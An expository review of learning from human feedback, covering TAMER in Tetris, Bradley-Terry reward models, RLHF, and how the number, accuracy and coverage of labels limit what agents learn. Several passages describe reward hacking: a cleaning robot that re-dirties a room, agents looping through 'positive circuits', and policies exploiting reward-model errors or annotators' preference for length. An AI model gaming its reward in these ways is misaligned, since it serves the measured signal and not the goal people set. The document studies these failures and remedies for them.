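# Amount and quality of human feedback as limits on learning from human rewards and preferences

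## How agents learn from human rewards and preferences

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, the *agent*, acquires a skill from people's judgements of its behaviour. These judgements take two main forms. A *human reward* is a positive or negative signal about what the agent has just done, given by a *trainer* who watches it learn. A *preference label* is a person's judgement of which of two behaviours or texts is better. For language models, these labels come mostly from paid *annotators*, who compare stored outputs rather than watching the model learn. In both cases, the agent learns what it should do from the judgements, so their number and accuracy limit what it can learn. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) expected their agents' performance to be limited by the information the trainer provided.

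People train agents from human rewards and preferences because many goals are easier to recognise than to program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that turns each outcome into a number, and the agent searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects a high total. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write that these rules leave out part of what the designer intended, and the agent maximises what is left. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that dirties the room again to keep earning reward for cleaning it. Trial and error is also slow. An agent that starts from nothing can need millions of samples to learn an Atari game that a person would call simple.

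A trainer can avoid both problems if she can tell good behaviour from bad. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argue that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, and that some tasks, such as piloting a helicopter, are too hard for most people to demonstrate but not to judge. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly say that the trainer must judge the task well but need not perform it well. Trainers differ in how well they can judge.

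### The Tetris task

Several of the experiments on human trainers use Tetris. In this game, pieces of seven shapes, each made of four blocks, fall one at a time onto a board, typically 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. When blocks fill a row, it disappears and everything above it drops down. The game ends when the stack rises past the top. The score is the number of rows cleared, which also reflects how long the agent survived, since each cleared row makes room for more pieces.

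The agent plays a simpler version of the game than a person does. It picks each piece's final resting place from a list of legal ones, and a separate routine moves the piece there, whereas a person has to steer the piece left and right and rotate it. Each placement is one *time step*. The task is still hard because the next piece is random and the board has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations, far too many for a trainer to judge one by one. The agent therefore has to generalise, and to do that it needs the board described by a manageable number of features.

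Knox and Stone's first Tetris agent used 22 features. The agents in later studies used 46. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) lists them: the heights of the 10 columns, the 9 differences between neighbouring columns, the height of the tallest column, the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them), the total depth of the wells (narrow shafts between higher columns), the depth of the deepest well, and the squares of all 23 of these. The agent represents each placement by the change in each of the 46 features, which is the value after the placement, with any full rows removed, minus the value before.

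Scores during training are noisy because the pieces are random and the agent is still changing. Researchers therefore save copies of the agent at intervals and later test each copy without further feedback to measure its *offline performance*. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, saved a copy every 80 time steps and had it play 20 games; Li and colleagues did the same every 200 steps.

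### TAMER, step by step

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the trainer's reward and takes the action with the highest prediction. The trainer presses one key for +1 and another for −1, and can press a key several times for emphasis. In the experiments of Knox and colleagues, the presses for one placement added up to a value between −4 and +4.

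For Tetris the predictor is a weighted sum. Each feature change fᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the predicted reward Ĥ is the sum of all the products wᵢ × fᵢ. When the trainer gives a reward h, the agent compares it with the prediction and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate, a procedure called gradient descent:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (h − Ĥ) × fᵢ

The designer sets the step size α to a small constant. A feature that did not change (fᵢ = 0) keeps its weight, and larger prediction errors change the weights more.

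An invented example has two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, with weights of −0.10 and −0.20. Placement A would create two holes and leave the tallest column unchanged, so its predicted reward is −0.10 × 2 = −0.20. Placement B would create no holes but raise the tallest column by two, so its predicted reward is −0.20 × 2 = −0.40. The agent chooses A. The trainer dislikes the holes and presses the negative key once, so h = −1 and the error is −1 − (−0.20) = −0.80. With α = 0.1, the weight for holes becomes −0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.80) × 2 = −0.26, and the weight for height does not change. The prediction for A is now −0.52, below the −0.40 for B, so the agent would choose B if the same choice came up again.

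One key press has reversed a decision and lowered the prediction for every other placement that makes a hole, on every other board. This is why TAMER learns quickly. It also lets the agent try new actions without choosing any at random, because the trainer punishes an unwanted action until another action has a higher prediction. The approach falls short only where the trainer does not know of a better action or cannot tell how good it is.

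A trainer's button press always comes a moment after the behaviour it refers to. This causes little trouble in Tetris, because the pieces fall slowly enough that the agent can credit the whole reward to the previous placement. In faster tasks, the agent needs a rule for dividing the reward among recent time steps. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, Knox and Stone had the agent act about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond. They used a probability distribution over the trainer's delay to give each recent time step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. They assumed that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds, and for Mountain Car they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step (0 to 0.15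 seconds ago) gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent then makes a single update on the weighted mixture of their features. Some credit will go to the wrong action, but only to one taken shortly before or after the right one.

The algorithm also needs a rule for when the trainer gives no feedback. The 2009 algorithm makes no update when the reward is zero, since the trainer may have looked away, or may have left because she was satisfied. In the version that Li and colleagues used to study displays, and that later leaderboard studies also used, learning stops until the next key press. A trainer who watches for ten minutes without pressing a key teaches the agent nothing in that time, even if she was silent because she approved.

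### Why TAMER ignores future reward

Most reinforcement learning agents try to maximise a discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. When a programmer has written the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9. TAMER sets γ to 0, so only the reward for the immediate action counts.

The argument for this is that the trainer has already considered the future when she gives a reward. She punishes a placement that buries a gap because of the trouble it will cause ten pieces later. Knox and colleagues compare her reward to a noisy sample of the long-term return, based on how she expects play to continue. If that is right, adding up her future rewards would count the same consequences more than once. The agent would also learn her mistakes about the future, because it has no other information about what will happen.

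A second argument comes from how people give reward. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that trainers give more positive than negative reward, and that this bias causes problems in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every sensible step towards a door. An agent that adds up future rewards can collect more by circling through approved steps forever than by going through the door, because reaching the goal ends the rewards. Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits". An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to circle, since it considers only the next reward. Earlier systems that learned from human reward also discounted the future more steeply than is usual, several of them with γ between 0.7 and 0.9, though the researchers who built them did not remark on it.

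The short horizon makes more work for the trainer, who has to judge individual actions. A more farsighted agent could in principle work out the steps from a few rewards near the goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) describe methods that seek long-term reward as easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design. The 2015 article reports the first such method to succeed with human trainers. It worked once the researchers treated the task as one continuing session, so that the agent could keep receiving reward after reaching the goal.

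In its first Tetris experiment, TAMER learned fast and then levelled off. Nine people trained agents, four of them with no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and about 15 minutes of real training. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The strongest automatic method in the comparison eventually reached 586,103, but it needed 3,000 games and did not begin to improve until game 500 or later. Based on only an informal analysis, Knox and Stone suspected that the learning rule, with its constant step size and simple weighted sum, limited the agents' performance, rather than the trainers. An agent's score may therefore be a poor measure of feedback quality, because a weak agent may have had a good trainer.

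### Preference labels and the reward model

A trainer who presses +1 or −1 has to rate what she sees on a scale, which is awkward for a paragraph of text, such as a decent but slightly long-winded answer. In such cases, a person can often say which of two answers she prefers without scoring either. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

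A preference label gives only an order, and the agent needs a score that it can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

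Equal rewards give a probability of one half. As the gap widens, the probability approaches certainty.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The user preferred the second answer. Suppose a *reward model*, a function that predicts such judgements, currently scores the Zuma answer at 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer at 1.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person will prefer the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would give the same probability. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

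Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the labels they collected as probable as possible, which means maximising the average logarithm of the labels' probabilities. Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. In the example, the model gave the person's choice, Ramaphosa, a probability of 0.73, so the push is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If she had clicked on the wrong answer by mistake, the push would have been 0.73 in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strong. Enough correct labels will outweigh a single mistake, but a mistake on a case the model had right moves the model further than a correct label does.

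The formula does allow for some disagreement. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 27% of answers will go the other way, and it predicts more disagreement the closer the two responses are. That fits a careful annotator who hesitates over close calls better than one who clicks without reading and so makes as many mistakes on easy pairs as on hard ones.

### The RLHF sequence

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the standard procedure for making a language model's answers more helpful and less harmful. Liu and colleagues describe it in stages. Developers start with a model that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. They first train it further on good answers written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next they have it produce several answers to the same prompt, collect preference labels on pairs of them and fit the reward model to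 these labels. The reward model is often a language model whose final layer has been replaced with an output that produces one number.

In the last stage the language model becomes the agent. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two terms:

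average reward − τ × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers have shifted, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without this penalty, the agent can start giving answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, depends on the same preference labels but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

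RLHF and TAMER both fit a predictor to human judgements so that people do not have to judge everything, which Poole and Lee note would often be too expensive. Many RLHF methods also treat each prompt as a separate problem in which the whole answer is one action, so there is no later reward to add up. The two approaches differ in when the person can step in. A TAMER trainer sees the effect of her last key press within seconds and can correct it. An annotator in the basic RLHF sequence finishes before the language model starts learning from the reward model, so she cannot step in if her labels mislead it.

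### Amount, quality and engagement

Li, Hung and colleagues argue in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* that a TAMER agent's performance depends critically on the quality and quantity of the feedback. These are easy to confuse with each other and with the trainer's involvement.

The *amount* of feedback is the number of judgements that the agent receives, whether rewards or preference labels. If a trainer presses a key four times for one Tetris placement, the trainer has given four signals, but the agent gets one example to learn from, with a stronger label. Li and colleagues therefore counted both the presses and the time steps with feedback.

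*Engagement* is how long a person trains the agent, how many judgements she gives and how often she gives them. It tends to fade, and several TAMER studies found that trainers gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards. Designers try to raise engagement because an interface can influence it, but whether this produces a better agent depends on the quality of the feedback.

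*Quality* covers whether a judgement is correct, meaning that it reflects the goal, and whether it concerns a case worth judging. If the trainer in the Tetris example had pressed the positive key by mistake, the error would have been +1.20 and the weight for holes would have gone from −0.10 to +0.14. The agent would then have started to favour placements that make holes. For preference labels, the measure of correctness is the *label error rate*, the share of labels that are incorrect.

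Correctness is harder to define in live training than this suggests, because trainers seem to raise their standards as the agent improves. A trainer may praise a placement in the first game and give no reward for the same placement in the fourth, without being mistaken either time. Knox and Stone had not tested this in 2009, but they allowed for it by choosing a learning rule that updates with each new reward, so later judgements can override earlier ones.

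A correct judgement can also be nearly useless. Suppose the Tetris trainer punishes placement A a second time. The prediction is already −0.52, so the error has shrunk to −0.48 and the weight for holes moves by about 0.10, compared with 0.16 the first time. Each further repetition moves it less. Punishing this placement also never changes the weight for column height, because the placement doesn't change the height of the tallest column. Comparisons can be similarly uninformative. If a reward model already rates one answer 4 points above the other, it gives a 98% probability to the label that prefers the higher-rated answer, so receiving that label barely changes the model.

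Different trainers get different results. In a study by Knox and Stone, 19 people trained agents on the Mountain Car task. The agents trained by the best five people consistently beat two versions of a standard reinforcement learning program, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the better version. Some of this gap must be luck, because the researchers chose the best and worst trainers by their results. The scores alone also don't show whether a trainer gave too few rewards, gave wrong ones, or gave them in cases the agent had already learned.

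## Theory: what more labels and more accurate labels contribute

Simple statistical models estimate how much worse an agent performs when it learns from too few human judgements, wrong judgements or badly chosen cases, and show whether more labels can make up for the loss. The estimates depend on assumptions that real feedback only partly meets.

### The number of comparisons

Suppose that n annotators independently compare the same two answers, and that the true reward gap between the answers is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each annotator has a probability p of about 0.73 of choosing the better answer. A developer who sees only the labels can use the share of annotators who chose that answer as an estimate of p, and work back from p to the gap. The typical error of the estimated gap (its standard error) is about

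1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

If two answers' scores differ by 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.23 with 100 labels and 0.11 with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many labels because chance errors only partly cancel out. The error also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. This product is 0.25 for two equally good answers and 0.018 for a gap of 4, so measuring a gap of 4 takes about 14 times as many labels as measuring a gap of 0 with the same precision.

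A real reward model has many weights to estimate at once. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, like the prediction in TAMER's Tetris agent. In a language model, the features are the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. If the comparisons provide some information about every weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ

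error ≤ (C / γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the typical mistake in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs that annotators compared. C is a constant, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The factor γ shrinks as the range of possible rewards widens, for the same reason that lopsided pairs are less informative.

The bound falls with the square root of n, as in the example with two answers, and rises with the square root of d. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Other things being equal, a reward model with 4,096 features would need about 89 times as many comparisons as one with the 46 features of the later Tetris agents. Zhu and colleagues give no value for C, so the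 bound gives only such ratios, not the *sample complexity*. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that keeps the error below a chosen threshold with high probability.

A better fitting method would not change the ratios much. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much reward an agent loses by learning from the labels. In the hardest problems of this kind, no method can make that loss shrink faster than √(d/n), apart from a constant factor.

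The result assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, that the features stay fixed, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The last assumption matters because the proofs that the usual fit recovers the true parameters rely on it, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts. Many reward models don't have fixed features. Zhu and colleagues note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, could also adjust the layers that compute the features, so the labels had to determine more than the weights of the last layer.

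*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound without a weighted sum. The developer picks a reward function from a list of N candidates that includes the true one. The squared errors in the predicted gaps, added up over all n comparisons, stay below a constant times log(N/δ). Because this limit does not grow with n, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and its square root in proportion to 1/√n, as before. With δ at 5%, lengthening the list from a million candidates to a trillion less than doubles the bound on the squared error.

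### The length of a session

In live training, the number of judgements depends on how fast the trainer's engagement fades. As an illustration, suppose a trainer starts at 0.5 judgements per time step and her rate decays exponentially with a constant of 400 steps, so that it drops to 37% of its previous value every 400 steps. After T steps she has given

0.5 × 400 × (1 − e^(−T/400)) = 200 × (1 − e^(−T/400))

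judgements. That makes about 126 after 400 steps and 173 after 800, and the total never exceeds 200. If the error falls with the square root of the number of judgements, doubling the session from 400 to 800 steps reduces it by about 15%. Continuing forever would reduce it by about 20%. Halving it would take 506 judgements, which this trainer will never give.

The ceiling of 200 judgements is the starting rate multiplied by the decay constant, so doubling either one raises it to 400. In a short session, doubling the starting rate helps more. Over the first 400 steps, a trainer who starts at twice the rate gives 253 judgements, while one whose rate decays half as fast gives 157. An interface that slows the decline has its full effect only in a long session.

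This ceiling comes from assuming that the rate of judgements decays exponentially. If the rate instead levelled off at 0.05 judgements per step, the trainer would keep adding five judgements every 100 steps. The calculation also treats all judgements as equally useful, although a late one may be about boards that a beginner agent never reaches.

TAMER's learning rule also limits how far more rewards can reduce random error. With a single feature that changes by 1 at every step and the step size α = 0.1 from the earlier Tetris example, each new reward moves the weight a tenth of the way towards that reward, and the influence of older rewards fades. Even if the trainer gives thousands of rewards, the random error in the weight settles at the level of an average over (2 − α)/α = 19 rewards. A smaller α would average over more rewards, but the agent would learn more slowly and take longer to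 adapt to a trainer who raises her standards.

### Random errors

Now suppose that an annotator has a preference but clicks on the wrong answer with probability e, and that e is the same for every case. The probability that her label favours the better answer is then

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

A developer can tell from labels which of two answers is better only because the probability that a label favors the better answer differs from one half. If a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, that difference is multiplied by 1 − 2e, while the chance variation in the labels stays about the same or grows slightly. Precision increases with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the errors takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is about 1.6 times at an error rate of 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels contain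 no information. Reducing the error rate from 40% to 25% therefore saves more labels than reducing it from 25% to 10%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound with the same factor for direct preference optimisation, and show how to adapt their method to reward models. The method requires the error rate, e. They assume the developer knows it, but in practice they choose it by testing several values. For each label, they multiply the usual training loss by 1 − e, subtract e times the loss for the opposite label, and divide the result by 1 − 2e. On average, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given.

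Without such a correction, more labels give a precise estimate of the wrong gap. At an error rate of 25%, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.47 and a gap of 4 as 1.05. The better answer still comes out ahead, but a reward model that has to weigh several features against each other learns from distorted gaps. When Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a test with film reviews, an agent trained on an ordinary reward model earned an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.94 with the correction and 0.99 with clean labels.

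The correction removes the distortion, but more labels are still needed. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) studies labels deliberately flipped at random, at a known rate e, to hide each person's answer. Its error bound grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2e), and comes close to a lower bound that applies to every method. The extra error therefore comes from the labels themselves, and a better method can't remove it.

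Annotators are probably more likely to make errors in some cases than in others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error probability for each pair of answers, using features such as their length and how predictable their text is to a language model. An average error rate can hide how many more labels the hard cases need. If annotators make errors on 10% of an easy half of the cases and 40% of a hard half, the average is 25%, which would require four times as many labels as error-free labeling. But the easy half needs only 1.6 times as many, and the hard half needs 25 times as many.

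### Majority votes

Before fitting a model, developers can also reduce label errors by having several annotators judge each case and keeping the most common answer. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes this *majority voting* as easy to implement and a strong baseline compared with more complex ways of combining labels.

A majority vote of three labels is wrong if two or three of them are wrong. If each label is wrong with probability e and the errors are independent, this has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. At a 25% error rate per label, the vote is wrong about 15.6% of the time with three labels and 10.4% with five.

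| Error of one label | Vote of three | Vote of five | Vote of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Majority voting helps least when individual labels are least accurate. The majority vote of seven annotators who are each wrong 40% of the time is less accurate than a single annotator who is wrong 25% of the time.

Majority voting also discards information useful to a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry fit uses disagreement between labels to estimate how close two answers are. If the true reward gap is 1, a single label favours the better answer 73% of the time, but a majority vote of three favours it 82% of the time. A reward model fitted to the votes as if they were single labels would estimate a gap of about 1.5. Fitting it to all three labels avoids this overestimate.

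### Errors that annotators share

The figures in the table hold only if annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each annotator is wrong in 25% of cases, including 10% that everyone gets wrong, perhaps because the instructions are misleading, and that their other mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three then has an error rate of 16.7% and a vote of five has 13.2%, but adding more annotators can't bring the rate below 10%.

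Shared errors can also make a vote worse than a single label. Suppose an accurate short answer deserves 0.3 points more than a long one, but annotators are impressed by length and judge as if the long answer had an extra 0.5 points. A single annotator then wrongly chooses the long answer 55% of the time, and a majority vote of five raises that error rate to 59%. With enough votes, the long answer wins almost every time.

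The reward model's random error also shrinks as n grows, but the extra half point for length stays, and the model fits it more precisely. The agent then learns to write longer answers because the reward model has correctly learned the annotators' preference for them. To fix this, developers need better instructions, annotators who don't share the habit, or a separate way to check the answers.

In live training, a single trainer may provide all the feedback, so her misunderstandings act like shared errors. If she believes that deep wells are good in Tetris, she will reward them every time, and a longer session gives her more chances to teach the mistake. Adding trainers would help only if they did not share her belief.

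### Cases that nobody judged

Even perfect labels contain little information about cases unlike those annotators judged. Zhu and colleagues bound the error on the pairs that people compared. If the two options in every pair have equally deep wells, the labels are equally likely under any weight for well depth, so no number of such labels can determine that weight.

The problem gets worse when the agent starts choosing actions, because it picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction may be high by mistake. Suppose annotators compare answers A and B a thousand times and find A better. Only one annotator compares B with a third answer, C, which is really 1 point worse than B. This single label has a 27% chance of favouring C. If it does, no other label contradicts it, so the fit makes C's reward as high as the method allows and the agent chooses C. Ten thousand more comparisons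 of A and B would not correct this error.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist at any sample size. In a four-action problem they construct, an agent that relies on the ordinary fit loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average for every n above 1. Their remedy is a *pessimistic* fit, which considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the labels, scores each possible way of behaving by the lowest reward any of those sets gives it, and chooses the one with the highest score. In the example with three answers, C could be very bad, so the agent would choose A. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic agent's loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues think the RLHF penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the agent near the kinds of answers people have judged.

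Coverage also affects how many labels an agent needs. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, this number is proportional to d × κ, where d is the number of features and κ compares how much the features can vary in the trained agent's answers with how little some of them vary in the fine-tuned model's answers. They consider it reasonable to expect κ to depend on d. If κ grows in proportion to d, doubling the number of features quadruples the number of labels needed.

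TAMER's live feedback reduces this problem, but the trainer can't judge a placement the agent never makes. Developers of reward models can instead choose pairs that differ in features the earlier comparisons covered poorly, which is one form of query selection.

### One label on many cases or several on few

Each repeated label uses money or time that could have gone to labeling a new case. For a budget of 12,000 labels, *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares labeling 12,000 cases once each with labeling 4,000 cases three times each and taking the majority vote.

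The 1/(1 − 2e)² rule gives a rough answer. If single labels have an error rate of 25%, the 12,000 single labels are worth 3,000 error-free ones. The 4,000 votes then have an error rate of 15.6% and are worth about 1,890. If the error rate of single labels is 40%, the figures are 480 and 350, so single labels are still worth more. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for tests that compare the accuracy of two classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories). The best way to find the more accurate one is to spend the budget on single labels for more cases.

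The rough calculation assumes that new cases cost nothing and that the learner makes full use of noisy labels. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, designed a method that comes closer to making full use of them. It trains a model on all the labels and compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions. Labels from workers who often disagree with the model get less weight in the next round of training. This can identify careless workers even if no two people label the same case, as long as each worker labels enough cases and their errors are independent. If all the workers made the same mistake, the model would learn it and they would look accurate.

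Khetan and colleagues prove an upper bound on their method's error. The bound is lowest with one label per case if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. At 75% accuracy, it is lower with three labels per case than with one, but this does not prove that three labels work better, because the bound only guarantees a maximum error. In their experiments, single labels remained best at much lower accuracy. They also tested the method on real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers had marked the objects they saw. With a fixed total of 35,000 annotations, one per photograph again gave the best result.

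Other learning methods benefit more from repeated labels. Khetan and colleagues tested a standard method for weighting workers on simulated labels, with only a fifth of the workers reliable. Results improved as the number of labels per case rose from one to five, even though this left fewer cases. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) reports that repeating labels becomes more important as noise increases. In its experiments, training on majority votes also worked better than training on every individual label for the same cases, although the votes discard information about how divided the labels were. A model trained in the ordinary way has to learn to ignore the wrong labels, and the rough calculation does not account for this.

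*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* points out that in practice both the number of labels and their quality can vary. A developer can pay for more careful work instead of more labels. By the same rule, a label with a 10% error rate is worth about 2.6 labels with a 25% error rate, so it is better value if it costs less than 2.6 times as much.

The developer needs to know the error rate to apply the rule, and having a second annotator repeat a small share of the labels helps estimate it. If errors are independent and each case has a clear answer, two annotators with error rate e disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% at an error rate of 10% and 37.5% at 25%. Close calls raise the disagreement rate even when annotators are careful, while shared errors lower it and make annotators look more accurate than they are.

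## Simulated trainers: errors, label budgets and the choice of questions

Researchers who want to measure how label errors affect an agent often replace the person with a *simulated trainer*, a program that answers by a known rule. They can't ask a person to be wrong in exactly 10% of cases, or to train the same agent ten times without remembering the earlier sessions. They usually start from a task that already has a programmed reward function. The program adds up the reward in two clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the clip with the higher total. The agent receives these answers but not the reward itself. The researchers can set the number of answers and the share of wrong ones, repeat the run as often as they like, and score the finished agent on the true reward.

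### People compared with a program that is always right

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated trainer mainly as a benchmark for human trainers. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. A reward model learned from these labels while the agent trained on the model's predictions, so new clips kept coming from the current agent. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The simulated trainer answered the same kind of question instantly and without error.

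On eight simulated robotics tasks, human contractors gave 700 labels per task and the program gave 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 labels, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from the program, they performed slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, in which a robot has to walk, where they were clearly better. Christiano and colleagues had told the contractors to prefer clips with the robot standing upright, and this instruction helped more than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright.

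On seven Atari games, contractors gave 5,500 labels per game. On most games the results were similar to or slightly worse than with the same number of labels from the program, and they often matched the results from 40% fewer labels from the program. If random mistakes were the only cause of this gap, the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule would put the contractors' error rate at about 11%. Christiano and colleagues list mistakes as one possible cause, but they also suspect that different contractors judged the same run inconsistently and that contractors worked at an uneven pace, which bunched the labels in narrow parts of the game.

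In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same type of algorithm on the true reward.

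All these comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single run, while the program's results are averages over three or five runs. Also, one of the researchers did the labelling on two of the robotics tasks.

The program also made it easy to test the timing of labels. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The agent had reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and there were no later labels to correct the reward model.

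### Programs that make mistakes

An agent that learns well from perfect answers may not learn well from a person. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore built simulated trainers with one flaw each. They tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. The walking agents received at most 500 to 2,000 answers, and most of the robot-arm agents received 10,000 or 20,000.

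| Simulated trainer | How it answers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses the answer with probability 10% | Often poor agents |
| Noisy on close calls | Picks a clip at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula | Often poor agents |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier steps in a clip, by a factor of 0.9 per step | No conclusion drawn |
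| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips contain very little reward | Better than perfect answers on the harder walking task |
| Tie-declaring | Declares a tie if the two totals are close | Better than perfect answers on the harder walking task |

The skipping and tie-declaring trainers used a threshold equal to a tenth of the current agent's average reward for a clip of that length, so the threshold rose as the agent improved. The short-sighted trainer gave the first step of a 50-step clip 0.6% as much weight as the last.

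The trainers that skip pairs or declare ties probably helped because the perfect trainer has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good. The reward model then treats a trivial difference as a real preference. A "tie" or "can't tell" button may therefore improve the labels, although it reduces the number of clear answers.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) singles out the mistaken trainer as especially harmful, citing the B-Pref results as evidence that 10% wrong labels can sharply degrade an agent. The damage is greater than theory suggests, since 1.6 times as many labels should compensate for that error rate. One likely reason is that the mistaken trainer errs as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that no reward function can explain such labels. A large neural network trained on a few hundred labels can also memorise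 the wrong ones.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for labeling errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Lee and colleagues tried a related remedy, training on targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, and found only marginal gains.

Cheng and colleagues instead try to find the wrong labels. Their method computes −ln(p) for each label, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to that answer. A label with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. The method trains the reward model on labels with low scores, ignores those with higher scores and reverses those with very high scores. Early in training, the reward model is unreliable, so the method may reject correct labels. It therefore begins with a lenient threshold and, before the first label arrives, trains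 the reward model on a substitute reward for exploring. In tests on six robotics tasks with a simulated trainer that made mistakes, the method clearly outperformed earlier ones.

Such results may depend on the kind of error. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that several methods tolerate 30% or even 40% wrong labels, but that their developers tested them by giving every label the same chance of being reversed. A filter that looks for surprising labels may miss errors that follow a pattern. Researchers still use the B-Pref trainers, sometimes with several flaws at once. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), the harsher of two settings combines 20% reversed labels, 25% skipped questions, short-sighted judgements and ties.

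### How a program chooses the next question

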